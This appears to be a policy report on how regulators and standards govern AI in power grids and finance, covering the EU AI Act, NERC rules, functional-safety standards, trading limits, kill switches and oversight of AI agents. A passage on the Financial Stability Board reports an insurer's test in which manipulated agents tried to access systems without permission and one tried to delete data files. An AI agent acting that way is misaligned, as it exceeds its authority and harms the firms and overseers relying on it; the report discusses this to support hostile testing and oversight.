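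The system's maker must manage risks throughout its life, control the quality of its training data, keep technical documentation and design the system to record events automatically. People must be able to oversee the system, and it must be suitably accurate, robust and secure. The maker can normally assess a grid system without an outside inspector. The utility must follow the instructions, assign trained people to oversee the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If the system causes a serious and irreversible disruption to critical infrastructure, the maker must notify the authorities within two days of learning of it.

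The Act is less clear about which grid software counts as a safety component. An AI that shuts down an overheating transformer before it catches fire fits the definition well, but a demand forecast probably does not. An AI that controls batteries to keep frequency stable is a harder case. Its failure could endanger equipment, which suggests it qualifies, but the Act's introductory text describes safety components as protecting infrastructure without being necessary for it to function, and a grid may need those batteries to function. Software used only for cybersecurity does not count.

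An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since July, postponed the start of these duties from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. Most systems already in use on the starting date are exempt until someone significantly changes their design, so a controller installed in 2027 could run for years without meeting the requirements.

The EU also has a cyber-security code for electricity, adopted in 2024 and still being phased in. It applies to companies that matter to cross-border power flows and, like NERC's standards, ranks them by how much disruption an attack could cause. These companies must assess their risks in a three-year cycle, apply minimum or advanced controls, set security requirements for suppliers and report serious attacks quickly. The code would cover tampering with an AI system, but not bad decisions caused by poor training.

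### Britain's approach

Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act. Large electricity companies must manage risks to their computer systems under the Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018, and can be fined up to £17 million if they fail to. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, as introduced to Parliament in November 2025, would extend such duties to companies that remotely control at least 300 megawatts of smart appliances, equivalent to about 43,000 car chargers at 7 kilowatts each. The bill is one of the few measures aimed at large numbers of small devices that one company controls, but it covers the security of that control and not whether the charging software makes good decisions.

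The government's energy cyber strategy of May 2026 sets policy for the sector but does not bind companies. Ofgem's guidance on AI, published in 2025, is also voluntary. It covers governance, risk management and staff skills, and Ofgem asks companies to use AI in ways that are safe, secure, fair and environmentally sustainable. A company is still responsible if its AI causes it to breach its licence. This lets Ofgem apply the same rules to old and new software, but a company may not learn whether its precautions were good enough until something has gone wrong.

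### Functional-safety standards

Functional safety concerns automatic systems that people rely on to prevent physical harm, such as one that shuts down a turbine spinning too fast. The basic international standard for functional safety, IEC 61508, has four safety integrity levels. For a function that acts only when needed, the chance of failure each time must be below 1 in 10 at level 1, 1 in 100 at level 2, 1 in 1,000 at level 3 and 1 in 10,000 at level 4.

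By the 3/n rule, testing alone could support a claim of level 3 only after about 3,000 successful operations in a row. A function needed ten times a year would take 300 years to reach that number. The standard therefore relies heavily on how engineers build the system. They specify what it must do, trace each requirement to a part of the design and review that part. This is difficult for a learned model, which has no line of code that corresponds to a requirement. The 2010 edition recommends against using AI to correct faults in software at level 2 or above.

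ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024), a technical report from the international standards bodies, separates AI that engineers can assess with existing safety standards from AI that needs additional methods and AI for which no adequate method is known. It also distinguishes AI that makes safety decisions from AI that only helps engineers design a safety system or works alongside one. The report contains no requirements, so a product cannot comply with it. In practice, it is easiest to keep the AI out of the safety function and use a simple device that performs that function regardless of what the AI does.

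IEC 61508 addresses physical harm rather than maintaining the power supply, so it may not apply to an AI that could cause a blackout without directly injuring anyone. The International Society of Automation (2025) has called for "bright-line criteria" for acceptable uses of AI in industrial control, with a focus on energy. Such criteria would be easier to audit than general principles, but would need frequent revision as AI improves.

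### What the cyber agencies recommend

The most detailed official advice on AI in operational technology came out in December 2025. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) is the joint work of the US cyber-security agency CISA and agencies from Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the UK. It has four principles:

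1. Understand AI's particular risks, and train staff to recognise them.
2. Use AI only where there is a good case for it, and examine the data and suppliers it depends on.
3. Assign responsibility for the AI, and test it before and after it goes into service.
4. Build in oversight and a safe way for it to fail.

To apply the second principle, a company should first ask whether an established tool would do the job. The agencies give a hypothetical example of an AI that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead. Before approving it, the company sets targets, such as 25 per cent less downtime, and limits, such as collecting data with no more than 80 per cent of the network's capacity. The company can then reject the AI if it doesn't meet them.

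The agencies prefer that the control network send data out to the AI, ideally over a one-way link, so that the AI has no permanent route back in. An intruder who took over the AI could then read the data but could not use that link to reach a breaker. This setup suits forecasting and maintenance, but an AI that controls equipment has to send commands, so it loses much of this protection.

The agencies advise companies to limit AI's active control of equipment without a person involved. They state that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". Operators should practise running equipment manually and check the AI against other evidence, such as a separate voltage reading. They should also know how often its alarms are false. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 transformers are about to fail, and the AI detects 9 of them but also flags 5 per cent of the healthy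 ones. Only 9 of its about 59 alarms are real, and staff may start to ignore the alarms.

The agencies recommend that companies set thresholds for returning to conventional automation or manual control, and add the AI's possible failures to their emergency plans. They also recommend that buyers demand a list of software components, a way to switch AI features off, and a warning if the supplier finds that the AI can give improper advice. That warning would help with the model-update gap, though customers might discover the problem before the supplier does.

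The principles are explicitly voluntary. CISA and its partners acknowledge that existing international AI standards mostly suit office computing, and that it is unclear whether tools for explaining AI decisions are good enough for operational technology.

### Two frameworks for utilities

Through a project called SAFERai.power, the electricity research institute EPRI is turning such principles into a method that utilities can share. According to EPRI's *SAFERai*, each important use of AI will have a risk file that records its purpose, data, limits, test results, incidents and the events that should trigger a new assessment. Autonomy ranges from advice, through supervised action and guarded autonomy, to exceptional autonomous use. Safeguards increase with the AI's authority and the severity of its potential mistakes.

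The framework's best feature is that suppliers and utilities provide separate evidence. A supplier can show that its product works as intended, but only the utility knows which permissions it granted and how it trained its staff. The framework is still being developed, and the full set of tools is due in 2028, so there are no results yet. AI suppliers can also become members and help write it. Members pay $15,000 to $40,000 a year depending on their size, and EPRI maintains that paying more does not give a member more influence.

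Idaho National Laboratory's Cognito framework helps a utility decide whether it is ready for an AI project at all. Jones, Stewart and colleagues (2026), in *Cognito Framework Workbook*, set out five steps:

1. Identify the business problem.
2. Choose a use of AI that fits it.
3. Check the utility's readiness, including its data, money, staff and legal duties.
4. Plan the project and decide whether to build or buy.
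5. Choose the safeguards.

The workbook ranks uses of AI by how serious a failure would be and asks about failures of availability, accuracy and speed. Its warning signs are specific, such as data less than 80 per cent complete. One utility planned to use ChatGPT for outage planning, but found at the workbook's third step that its company agreements did not allow this, and switched to an approved service before writing any code. This example shows that the workbook's questions can prevent wasted work, but it provides no evidence about safety. Jones and colleagues stress that their list of safeguards is not a compliance checklist.

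### A control-room assistant that gains the power to switch

Take the earlier example of an assistant that a utility approved only for searching documents, and whose supplier later lets it send commands. If control-room staff use it and it can now open circuit breakers, the duties change as follows:

| Rule or guidance | Assistant that only searches | Assistant that can open breakers |
|---|---|---|
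| NERC CIP | Control of access to sensitive grid information | Also impact ranking, network protection, security logs and change control |
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Probably no high-risk duties | High-risk duties if it counts as a safety component |
| IEC 61508 | Not relevant | Relevant if people rely on it to prevent physical harm |
| CISA and partners | One-way data flow, and staff who can check its answers | Also operating limits, human approval and a tested fallback |
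| SAFERai.power | Advisory | Supervised action or guarded autonomy, with stronger safeguards |
| Cognito | Lower consequence level | Higher consequence level, and a question about manual override |

The assistant now meets the criterion in NERC's 15-minute test and would probably receive the same impact rating as the control centre. Requiring an operator to approve each command is a sensible precaution but is unlikely to change this, because the test includes misuse. An attacker who stole the assistant's login details might be able to send commands without going through the approval screen.

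In the EU, if a utility itself gives a general-purpose assistant a new purpose that makes it high-risk, the utility takes on the maker's duties, including the technical documentation. It may not be able to produce this documentation for a model it did not build.

The utility is more likely to learn of the new feature through access rules than through change rules. If the assistant needs its own account to send commands, someone has to authorise that account, but if it works through an operator's existing account, the utility may not notice the feature until an inspection or an unexpected switching action.

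### What exercises have tested, and whether the rules work

Every two years, NERC runs GridEx, a large exercise in which utilities and government agencies respond to simulated attacks on the grid. About 250 organisations took part in 2023, and the latest exercise was in November 2025. Participants receive a script of cyber and physical attacks and practise sharing information, restoring power and working without normal communications, while the real grid runs as usual. Senior executives and officials separately discuss a severe scenario.

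GridEx is good at exposing gaps in plans, such as when two organisations each expect the other to act. It does not test whether a controller or its protections work. No public account appears to describe an exercise in which utilities had to detect and override bad advice from their own AI. Organisers could easily add this, for example by having the AI recommend energising a line while a crew is repairing it.

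No public study appears to measure whether NERC's cyber rules, or any of the newer AI rules, reduce incidents. FERC's audits measure compliance. In its low-impact order, FERC estimated that 1,673 companies would spend about $25 million on paperwork over three years, and that each of the 406 small ones would have a further one-time cost of about $19,000. It did not estimate how many attacks the rule would prevent.

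Serious incidents are too rare for regulators to tell quickly whether a new rule works. Suppose a region has two a year on average and a new rule halves the rate. A year with no more than one incident would be weak evidence that the rule worked, because about 41 per cent of years would be like that at the old rate. Over five years, the expected total would drop from ten to five, and at the old rate there would be only about a 7 per cent chance of five or fewer. But attackers and technology would also have changed by then, so the rule might not explain the drop. Regulators could learn sooner by counting smaller events, such as blocked intrusions, unapproved model changes and occasions when operators overruled an AI tool.

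## Controls and rules for AI in finance

Brokers and exchanges have used automatic limits on trading software for years. These limits apply to an order whether it comes from a person, a fixed program or an AI agent. But most rules that mention AI are voluntary and concern how a firm manages its models and suppliers.

### Limits on orders and positions

A pre-trade limit is an automatic check on an order before it reaches the exchange. Under the US Market Access Rule, adopted by the SEC in 2010, brokers must block orders that exceed a preset amount of credit or capital, or that look like mistakes because of their price, size or repetition. The EU's more specific technical standards for algorithmic trading require firms to limit each order's price, value and volume, and the number of messages they send. If a strategy repeats itself a set number of times, it must stop until a member of staff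 turns it back on.

Limits on single orders do little to restrain a program that sends many orders. Suppose an AI agent may send up to 100 orders a minute, each worth no more than $1 million. It could sell $100 million of shares a minute without breaking either limit, but a $20 million limit on its total position would stop it after 12 seconds. Knight Capital had a limit on its total position, but that limit could not block orders.

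A broker doesn't have to understand an agent to apply these checks, which makes them more dependable than instructions in a prompt. They limit how fast an agent can lose money, but they don't test whether its trades are sensible. An agent that loses $100,000 a day within its limits loses about $25 million in a year. A limit also covers only the orders that pass through it. If an agent trades through three brokers that each allow $20 million, it can build up $60 million in positions unless its own firm adds them up.

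### Kill switches

Staff who see a program misbehaving can use a kill switch, which cancels its waiting orders and blocks new ones. EU firms must be able to immediately cancel all their waiting orders at every exchange, and their monitoring must raise an alert within five seconds of a problem. The US rule does not explicitly require a kill switch, though many exchanges offer one.

A kill switch does not undo trades an AI agent has already made. Suppose an agent buys $50 million of shares and is about to sell the same amount of futures to protect the firm against a fall in the market. If staff stop the agent between the two trades, a 4 per cent fall costs the firm $2 million. A gradual handover to staff may be safer in such cases. The FSB's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a consultation report published in June, defines a kill switch as anything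 from complete shutdown to a step-by-step return to human operation.

### Do trading halts calm markets?

A trading halt applies to everyone who trades on the exchange. In the United States, trading in all shares stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7 per cent below the previous day's close, and again if the fall reaches 13 per cent. These two halts apply only before 3:25 p.m., but a fall of 20 per cent ends trading for the day at any time. Individual shares have their own price bands, normally 5 per cent either side of the recent average price for large companies. If a share is stuck at the edge of its band for 15 seconds, trading in it pauses for five minutes. EU exchanges must also be able to halt trading after a large price move, but they set their own thresholds.

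The 7 per cent halt took effect on four days in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. The index never fell by 13 per cent, although it closed 12 per cent down on March 16. A working group of exchanges and trading firms concluded that the halts had calmed the market. That may be right, but nobody can observe the same four days without a halt, and the exchanges were assessing their own mechanism.

China fared much worse with trading halts. In January 2016 it introduced a 15-minute halt when the market fell 5 per cent and a closure for the day when it fell 7 per cent. The market triggered both on the first day and again three days later, each time falling the last 2 percentage points within minutes of reopening. The regulator suspended the system that week.

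Economists call the pull of prices towards a circuit breaker's threshold the magnet effect. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) explains it with a model of investors who disagree about what shares are worth. Nobody can sell during a halt, so optimists who have borrowed to buy shares reduce their holdings before one begins. The more pessimistic investors then set the price. In the model, the circuit breaker makes the price fall further, become more volatile near the threshold and be more likely to reach it.

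Evidence from real markets is mixed. Cho, Russell and colleagues (2003) studied daily price limits in Taiwan and found that prices accelerated towards the upper limit, known as a magnet effect, but only weak evidence that they did so towards the lower one. Abad and Pascual (2007) found no magnet effect in Spain, where reaching a limit started a short auction. The difference makes sense if investors mainly fear being unable to trade, because an auction soon lets them trade again. China's thresholds were also only 2 percentage points apart, compared with 6 for the first two in the United States.

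AI could strengthen the magnet effect. A program that learns by trial and error might find that selling after a 6 per cent fall is more profitable than waiting for the trading halt at 7 per cent. If many programs learned this, their selling would help to trigger the halt.

### When every agent is within its limits

Suppose the AI agents of 200 firms each sell $20 million of shares in the same few minutes. The total is $4 billion, about the size of the order that preceded the Flash Crash, yet no firm has exceeded its limit. The controls work very differently in this case:

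| Control | One faulty agent | Many compliant agents selling together |
|---|---|---|
| Order and position limits | Stop it once it reaches the limit | Restrict only the combined total, which may be enormous |
| A firm's kill switch | Stops it if staff notice | Works, but each firm sees normal behaviour and has no reason to use it |
| Pause in one share | Gives time to find the fault | May move the selling to other shares |
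| Market-wide halt | Rarely needed | Stops share trading whatever the cause, though selling may resume |
| Limits on borrowing | Reduce the firm's losses | Reduce forced selling before the fall begins |

The market-wide halt is the only emergency measure here that does not require anyone to identify a culprit. How much it helps depends on why the agents sold. A 15-minute halt is long enough to correct a false headline that agents acted on, but if they sold because their losses had passed a threshold, those losses remain when trading resumes. In Kohli's simulation, different thresholds and staggered sales reduced this loss-triggered selling.

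In her June speech *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026) raised the possibility of a further control that would limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a crash. Such a control would need to identify the relevant orders. EU firms already mark orders that come from algorithms and identify the algorithm, but the mark doesn't show which underlying AI model influenced the order. Stopping all AI orders would also stop any AI that was buying. Breeden also suggested that agents' objectives could include public policy goals, which might make them less likely to sell in a panic, though nobody has shown how to do this reliably.

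### Checking models inside a bank

Banks use model risk management to deal with errors that trading limits don't prevent, such as a model approving too many bad loans over time. It has three main parts. The bank keeps an inventory that lists each model, its purpose and its owner. People who did not build the model validate it by examining its assumptions and testing it on data that was not used to develop it. The bank then monitors the model's results.

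Suppose a model predicts that 2 per cent of 10,000 borrowers, or 200 people, will default, and 260 do. If defaults were independent, chance would usually move the total by only about 14 either way, so the bank should investigate. The model may be out of date, or a recession may have affected many borrowers at once.

AI agents are harder to validate because there may be no single forecast to compare with an outcome, the agent may take different steps each time, and a supplier may replace the underlying model. An inventory also has to record what the agent can do, because a language model is much more dangerous when it has access to payments.

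In the United States, banks had followed the same guidance on managing the risks of their models since 2011. On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators, the OCC and the FDIC, replaced it. According to iason, a consultancy, the new guidance still includes model inventories, monitoring, and independent review by experts with enough authority to get a model changed. Banks also remain accountable for models they buy, even if the supplier reveals little about them.

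American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026) quotes the revision's statement that generative and agentic AI models "are not within the scope of this guidance" because they are new and changing quickly. Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* notes that the guidance still covers other kinds of AI and is for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. A large bank therefore has detailed advice for a conventional machine-learning model that scores car loans, but not for an agent that moves money.

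The exclusion of generative and agentic AI from the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* makes less practical difference than it might appear to. According to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, these systems still fall under the general risk management expectations for banks. The guidance is also not binding for the models it does cover, and a bank will not face supervisory criticism for failing to comply with it. But without a common method, two banks could test similar agents very differently and both consider their work adequate. The regulators plan to ask for public comments on banks' use of AI, including agents. Britain's principles for model risk, in force since 2024 for banks that use internal models to calculate their capital, have no such exclusion.

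### The Financial Stability Board's 12 practices

The Financial Stability Board covers generative AI and agents in the advice it published on October 15, after its consultation in June. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) lists the 12 practices in the final report. The first four concern the whole firm and the rest concern each use of AI:

1. Match the use of AI to the firm's strategy and appetite for risk, under senior oversight.
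2. Make clear who is responsible for AI.
3. Add AI's risks to existing risk management, and keep records of where the firm uses it.
4. Update skills and controls as the technology changes.
5. Assess how important and risky each use is, before and after it starts.
6. Choose a type of AI that suits the task and its risks.
7. Keep data accurate, complete and secure.
8. Understand how the AI reaches its results, or add other controls where this isn't possible.
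9. Test performance and keep monitoring it.
10. Match human oversight to the system's risk, complexity and autonomy.
11. Protect AI systems and prepare for AI-related cyber-attacks.
12. Manage dependence on outside suppliers.

Much of this is ordinary good management, and none of it is binding. The advice on human oversight is more specific. In the June draft, the FSB distinguished several forms. In one, a person approves every decision, as with a health insurance claim. In another, the AI works alone and calls in a person when its confidence is low or a customer is frustrated. For highly autonomous agents, people may instead decide how much freedom the system has and set its boundaries. Customers may also be able to challenge a decision, such as a loan refusal.

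For agents that handle money, the draft suggested human approval for transactions above a certain value, no direct access to payment systems and a record of every transaction. The approval threshold also needs a limit on the total an agent can move. If an agent needs approval only for payments above £10,000, it can make 1,000 payments of £9,000 and move £9 million without approval.

The draft also recommended analysing how people oversee an agent. If a reviewer has approved all of the last 1,000 recommendations, the agent may be excellent or the reviewer may have stopped reading them. A bank can't tell which from the approval rate, so it would need to recheck a sample or insert some deliberate mistakes, as with grid operators.

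The Financial Stability Board changed its advice on AI agents within four months. In June it suggested that firms adapt their staff controls to treat agents as "synthetic employees". It dropped this from the final version and warned that agents do not reason like humans and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways, according to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*. It also asked firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must get approval. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) also quotes a warning that an agent's capabilities can change when it gets new tools or prompts.

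One of the report's case studies supports this caution. When a large life insurer tested its agents, people manipulated some into trying to access systems without permission, and one agent tried to delete data files. The insurer found the problem before it caused harm, which is a good argument for hostile testing, but the case doesn't show how often agents behave this way in normal use.

According to the law firm Orrick (2026), the June version of the practices was not meant to address the risks of frontier models, though some of the practices would help with those risks. The practices also concern individual firms, so all 200 firms in the earlier example could follow them and still sell at the same time.

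### What the EU's AI Act covers

The EU's AI Act lists two high-risk uses specific to finance: assessing individuals' creditworthiness, and assessing risks and setting prices for their life and health insurance. AI that detects financial fraud is exempt from the credit category. The Act does not list trading, and its critical infrastructure category does not include banks or exchanges.

The Act's high-risk duties, such as human oversight and technical documentation, therefore apply to a model that refuses someone a €2,000 loan but not to an agent that trades billions of euros of futures. This is because the Act's main purpose in finance is to protect individuals from unfair decisions. Existing EU trading rules cover the trading agent, at least for limits, testing and kill switches. As in electricity, the high-risk duties do not start until December 2, 2027.

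### Suppliers that many firms share

A bank can test its own use of a cloud service but cannot inspect the supplier's whole operation. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, covers both banks and their suppliers. Financial firms must report serious technology incidents, keep a register of their technology contracts and have plans for leaving suppliers that support important functions. The most significant firms must also hire testers to attack their live systems, normally at least every three years.

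DORA also gives the EU's financial authorities direct oversight of critical suppliers. In November 2025 they named the first 19, including Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud businesses, the data company Bloomberg and several data-centre and telecoms companies. None of the 19 was mainly a developer of AI models, though some sell access to them.

The overseers can inspect a supplier and recommend changes. If the supplier refuses to cooperate with an inspection or a request for information, they can charge it up to 1 per cent of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day of delay, for up to six months. For a company with annual turnover of €100 billion, that is about €2.7 million a day, up to a total of about €500 million. The supplier can reject the recommendations. National supervisors can ultimately order banks to stop using a supplier's service, but if the supplier is a major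 cloud company, the order could cause the kind of disruption the law is meant to prevent.

Britain has a similar regime for critical third parties, and its regulators' rules took effect in January 2025. They apply only to companies that the Treasury designates. *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the Treasury had designated none by April 2026. Meg Hillier, who chairs Parliament's Treasury Committee, complained that the powers were "sitting unused while we remain vulnerable". The government expected to make its first decisions during 2026 but would not name the companies it was considering.

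Designation would have let regulators demand tests before the October power fault at Google Cloud and a report afterwards, though it would not have prevented the fault. Both regimes concentrate on keeping services secure and available, so an AI supplier could meet every availability target while its model gave thousands of clients the same bad advice.

### What supervisors demanded in 2026

AI-enabled cyber-attacks prompted the most urgent official action of the year. The approaches differ in how much they require. Most of the details below come from Reuters' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026), which relied on six unnamed people familiar with the matter:

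| Authorities | What they asked banks | How far it binds them |
|---|---|---|
| US regulators | What limits agents have, who approves their actions, whether the bank can audit their decisions and how it can shut them down | Information-gathering, with no instructions yet |
| European Central Bank | Plans against AI-enabled attacks by the end of October, including better backup and recovery | A deadline, set in a letter in July |
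| British authorities | Recovery systems separate from the bank's main technology, and use of frontier AI to find and fix flaws | Encouragement, with no new requirements intended |

The US questions cover the systems that April's model guidance excludes, as well as Chinese-developed AI and agents that banks use for cyber defence. Regulators can learn from the answers before they write rules, but banks cannot yet tell which answers would be unacceptable.

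Supervisors in the euro area also asked banks to map where they and their suppliers use AI, and to make sure they could switch systems off and restart them in a controlled way. Significant gaps remained at some firms in mid-October. Because banks' plans are confidential, outsiders can't tell how many gaps had closed by the deadline. A plan is also weaker evidence than a test, since a bank can describe a backup it has never tried to restore.

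In a joint statement in May, British authorities told firms to prepare to fix large numbers of flaws in outside software, including open-source programs, and to consider automated defences that can keep up with AI attackers, according to FinTech Global's *UK regulators warn firms on AI-driven cyber risks* (2026). Separate recovery systems go further but are expensive. Breeden asked whether some firms should have to maintain them, or whether one bank should be able to take over another's basic services during an attack, as in a programme Ukraine started in 2022. With either method, customers could keep paying for food and rent while engineers checked the damaged records.

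### Rehearsing an operational failure

The Bank of England's next Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test, due in 2027, should show whether such plans work together. An operational stress test checks whether firms can restore important services before a disruption harms the wider economy, whereas an ordinary bank stress test checks whether a bank has enough capital to survive losses.

Testing firms together is useful mainly because it can reveal conflicting assumptions in plans that look reasonable when examined separately. Suppose three banks each process 100,000 payments an hour and could handle 130,000. Each plans to send its customers to the other two if it fails. If one bank fails, the others can take 60,000 of its 100,000 payments. If a fault at a shared supplier stops two banks, the third can take only 30,000 of their 200,000.

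The Bank's system-wide exploratory scenario, an earlier market stress exercise that ended in 2024, found this kind of mismatch. About 50 firms described how they would respond to a severe shock, then reconsidered after learning what others had done. Some funds expected to borrow from banks that were not willing to lend to them. Breeden thinks AI makes such exercises more important. The next step could be to put the firms' actual trading agents into a simulation rather than ask managers what the agents would do. Project Logos is an early attempt at this.

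Cyber resilience tests can also change what counts as a good recovery. In the Bank's 2022 test, a hypothetical attack corrupted payment data. The test showed that trying to resume payments by the end of the day could sometimes do more harm than waiting, because banks might spread false records. An AI tool rewarded only for restoring service quickly would make the wrong choice in such a case.

Test scenarios now include AI. A British group of firms and authorities keeps a library of disruptions for tests. According to the FSB's consultation report, the 2026 edition includes one where an attacker uses generative AI and agents to get around a firm's controls, create staff accounts and commit fraud on a large scale. Such a test can show whether staff would notice the accounts and whom they would call. But it covers only the failure the organisers chose, and if firms only describe their responses,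 it cannot prove that a backup will start.

### The dispute over new rules for agents

British authorities long held that their existing rules were enough. In 2024 Breeden saw no need for the Bank to change its technology-neutral approach, though she warned against complacency, according to Slaughter and May's *New winds blowing*. That November the FSB also found that existing rules addressed many of AI's risks, but it called for a review of whether they were comprehensive.

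The Treasury Committee, a group of MPs that examines the work of the Treasury and financial regulators, later accused the authorities of a "wait-and-see" approach. The Bank rejected this in April 2026, saying it was using scenarios and simulations to study AI, including whether agents might sell together in a crisis. The two positions are compatible, because the Bank was actively studying the risk but had not introduced a control for it.

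In a speech on June 30, Breeden moved closer to the critics. She argued that the Bank's rules "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents", that nobody could realistically approve every action an agent takes, and that more sophisticated rules on governance and accountability may be needed. Reuters' *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI* (2026) called this a potential shift after years of the Bank insisting that existing rules were enough. As of October, however, British authorities still preferred to work with banks on cyber recovery without new requirements.

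If an agent makes 10,000 payments a day and a person needs 30 seconds to check each one before approving it, the checks take about 83 hours, or a full day's work for 12 people. This would remove much of the benefit of using an agent, and tired reviewers might approve nearly everything. Checking only the riskiest 2 per cent takes less than two hours, but it depends on identifying those payments correctly.

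Supporters of existing rules can accept all this. A bank is responsible for its payments and trades whatever software it uses, and a trading limit works the same way on an AI agent as on any other program. Detailed rules may also become outdated quickly. If regulators had made "synthetic employees" a legal requirement in June, they would have had to repeal it by October. The industry group GFMA (2026) asked the FSB to keep its advice proportionate and technology-neutral, and not to let its case studies become prescriptive rules. GFMA's members would have to pay for stricter rules, but that doesn't make the argument wrong.

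The strongest reply is that a regulator may struggle to find anyone at fault when an AI agent causes harm that nobody could have foreseen. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026), a paper by legal researchers that Microsoft helped to fund, argues that regulation normally assumes a firm's staff know the risks of an activity and can control them. A user sets an AI agent's goal, but the agent chooses the method, and the developer holds much of the knowledge about its weaknesses. The law usually judges a firm that relies on a machine or a human agent by what the firm could foresee and the precautions it took.

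Reed and colleagues propose keeping the regulated firm primarily responsible but giving some duties to developers and to companies that adapt their models. This would shift more of the work to those who can find faults early. It would also require financial regulators to supervise technology companies much more closely than they do now. Britain has been slow to designate even cloud providers for such supervision.

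A bank could reduce the problem under existing rules by refusing to give an agent powers that the bank cannot monitor or limit. This would help much less with the 200 agents that sell together, because each firm may already have taken every reasonable precaution. The case for new rules is therefore stronger for markets as a whole than for individual firms, although regulators still lack good data on how similar the agents are.

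Payments raise the more immediate legal question of who is liable when an AI agent makes a purchase its user would never have approved. If a customer asks an agent to refill her fridge and it spends £900, existing rules on unauthorised payments may not make clear whether she, her bank, the shop or the agent's supplier should bear the loss, since she did authorise the agent. Breeden listed consent, disputes and liability among the issues to settle, and the Treasury plans to consult on how payment rules should adapt to AI agents.
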